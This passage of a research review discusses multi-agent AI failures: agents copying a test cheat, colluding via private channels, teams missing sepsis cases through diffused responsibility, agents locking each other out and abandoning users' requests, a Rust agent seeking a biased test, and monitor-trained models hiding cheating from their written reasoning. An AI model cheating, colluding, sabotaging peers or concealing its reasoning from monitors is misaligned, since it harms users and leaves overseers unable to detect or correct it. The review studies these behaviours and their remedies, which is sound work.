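Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning the others. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Later warnings were much less effective. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

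One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so whether a model copies cheats may depend on the setting as well as the model.

### Measuring harm to a shared goal

In Vaid's experiments, a cheat is easy to define because the instructions forbid it. Other teams have only a common goal, and some members may serve each other at its expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure this as regret, the gap between the best score the group could have achieved and the score it got. A set of at least two agents is collusive to degree $\Delta$ if its choices cause

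$$F(\text{best joint choice}) - F(\text{actual joint choice}) \ge \Delta$$

where $F$ scores each outcome by the group's intended goal. If nobody knows the best choice, the result of normal operation can take its place.

As with difference rewards, the result depends on whom the score counts. In the two-seller game, high prices have a regret of 2 if $F$ includes customers. If $F$ counts only the sellers, high prices have a regret of 0 and ordinary competition has a regret of 4.

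Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 unmodified models on tasks such as assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents a private channel and measured whether this increased the pair's advantage over the rest of the group, compared with a group that had only a public channel. Without an instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. This is close to what chance would produce, since 11 or more would rise about one time in three if the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down. When the pair was instructed to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose for 15 models. By chance, 15 or more would rise only about one time in 100.

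The agents' messages didn't always match their actions. Some pairs discussed a plan to collude but chose actions that didn't carry it out, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A monitor that checks only messages or only actions will therefore miss some cases and raise false alarms in others. In further tests, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared data both significantly reduced collusion.

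### Teams in which nobody takes charge

A team can also fail its users or outsiders without any member seeking an advantage. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two conflicting goals: catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

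A single agent built a program that favoured safety more than a team's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team of one manager and eight coders caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent did. For two weaker models the gap was only 1 and 5 points. On another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so greater capability didn't always widen it.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders who each owned one part were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore or explain away a harm outside their part. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who had the authority to fix any part of the program. These changes affected only roles and instructions and required no new training.

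Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that served different researchers and shared a computing budget. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader raised the score at every team size. When the leader was prompted to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single coordinator.

More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message each other handled 70% of urgent cases properly, while agents with only shared notes and the calendar handled 81%. Three plain instructions, including one to complete the booking before ending the call, raised the messaging team's rate to 95%. The agents in these teams needed clearer priorities more than a new way to value one another's outcomes.

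Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which adds a further problem. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and in one run the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests they submitted. Giving each agent a different number can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed an average of 7.3 of 8 possible jobs when each had a different number, compared with 6.0 without numbers and 5.1 when they all saw the same number.

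Even a peaceful settlement can leave users worse off. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. In many runs, the agents sabotaged each other by locking each other out of the system, but Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. They sometimes did so by holding a speed contest and letting the winner keep the program. The losers then abandoned their users' requests. This outcome is probably better than sabotage, but the users had no say in the contest. The agent writing in Rust also looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

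### Rewards during training

The remedies described so far leave the models' weights unchanged. Training could in principle change the habits an agent brings to a new task, which a reward in the prompt cannot do, but there is much less evidence that it works. Opponent shaping has made small models cooperate in simple games, and Anthropic stopped Claude from forming cartels in a simulated vending market by removing some of its competitive training. Neither result shows how a reward term meant to discourage collusion would affect a capable model trained alongside others.

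Vaid describes a study of single agents by Baker and colleagues (2025) that used a monitor to detect cheating in a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Agents trained with a penalty for visible collusion might likewise learn to agree on prices without discussing them. Anthropic's sellers may already have done this without such training.

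Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose training agents on the warnings and fines that their enforcement program produces. Because these penalties depend on the firms' outputs rather than their messages, this would avoid rewarding agents for tidier messages. But it would also train them against the program's thresholds for specialisation and concentration, so two firms could learn to stay just below those limits while still overcharging customers. A reward based on prices would be harder to satisfy while overcharging, provided the trainer knew what competitive prices were.
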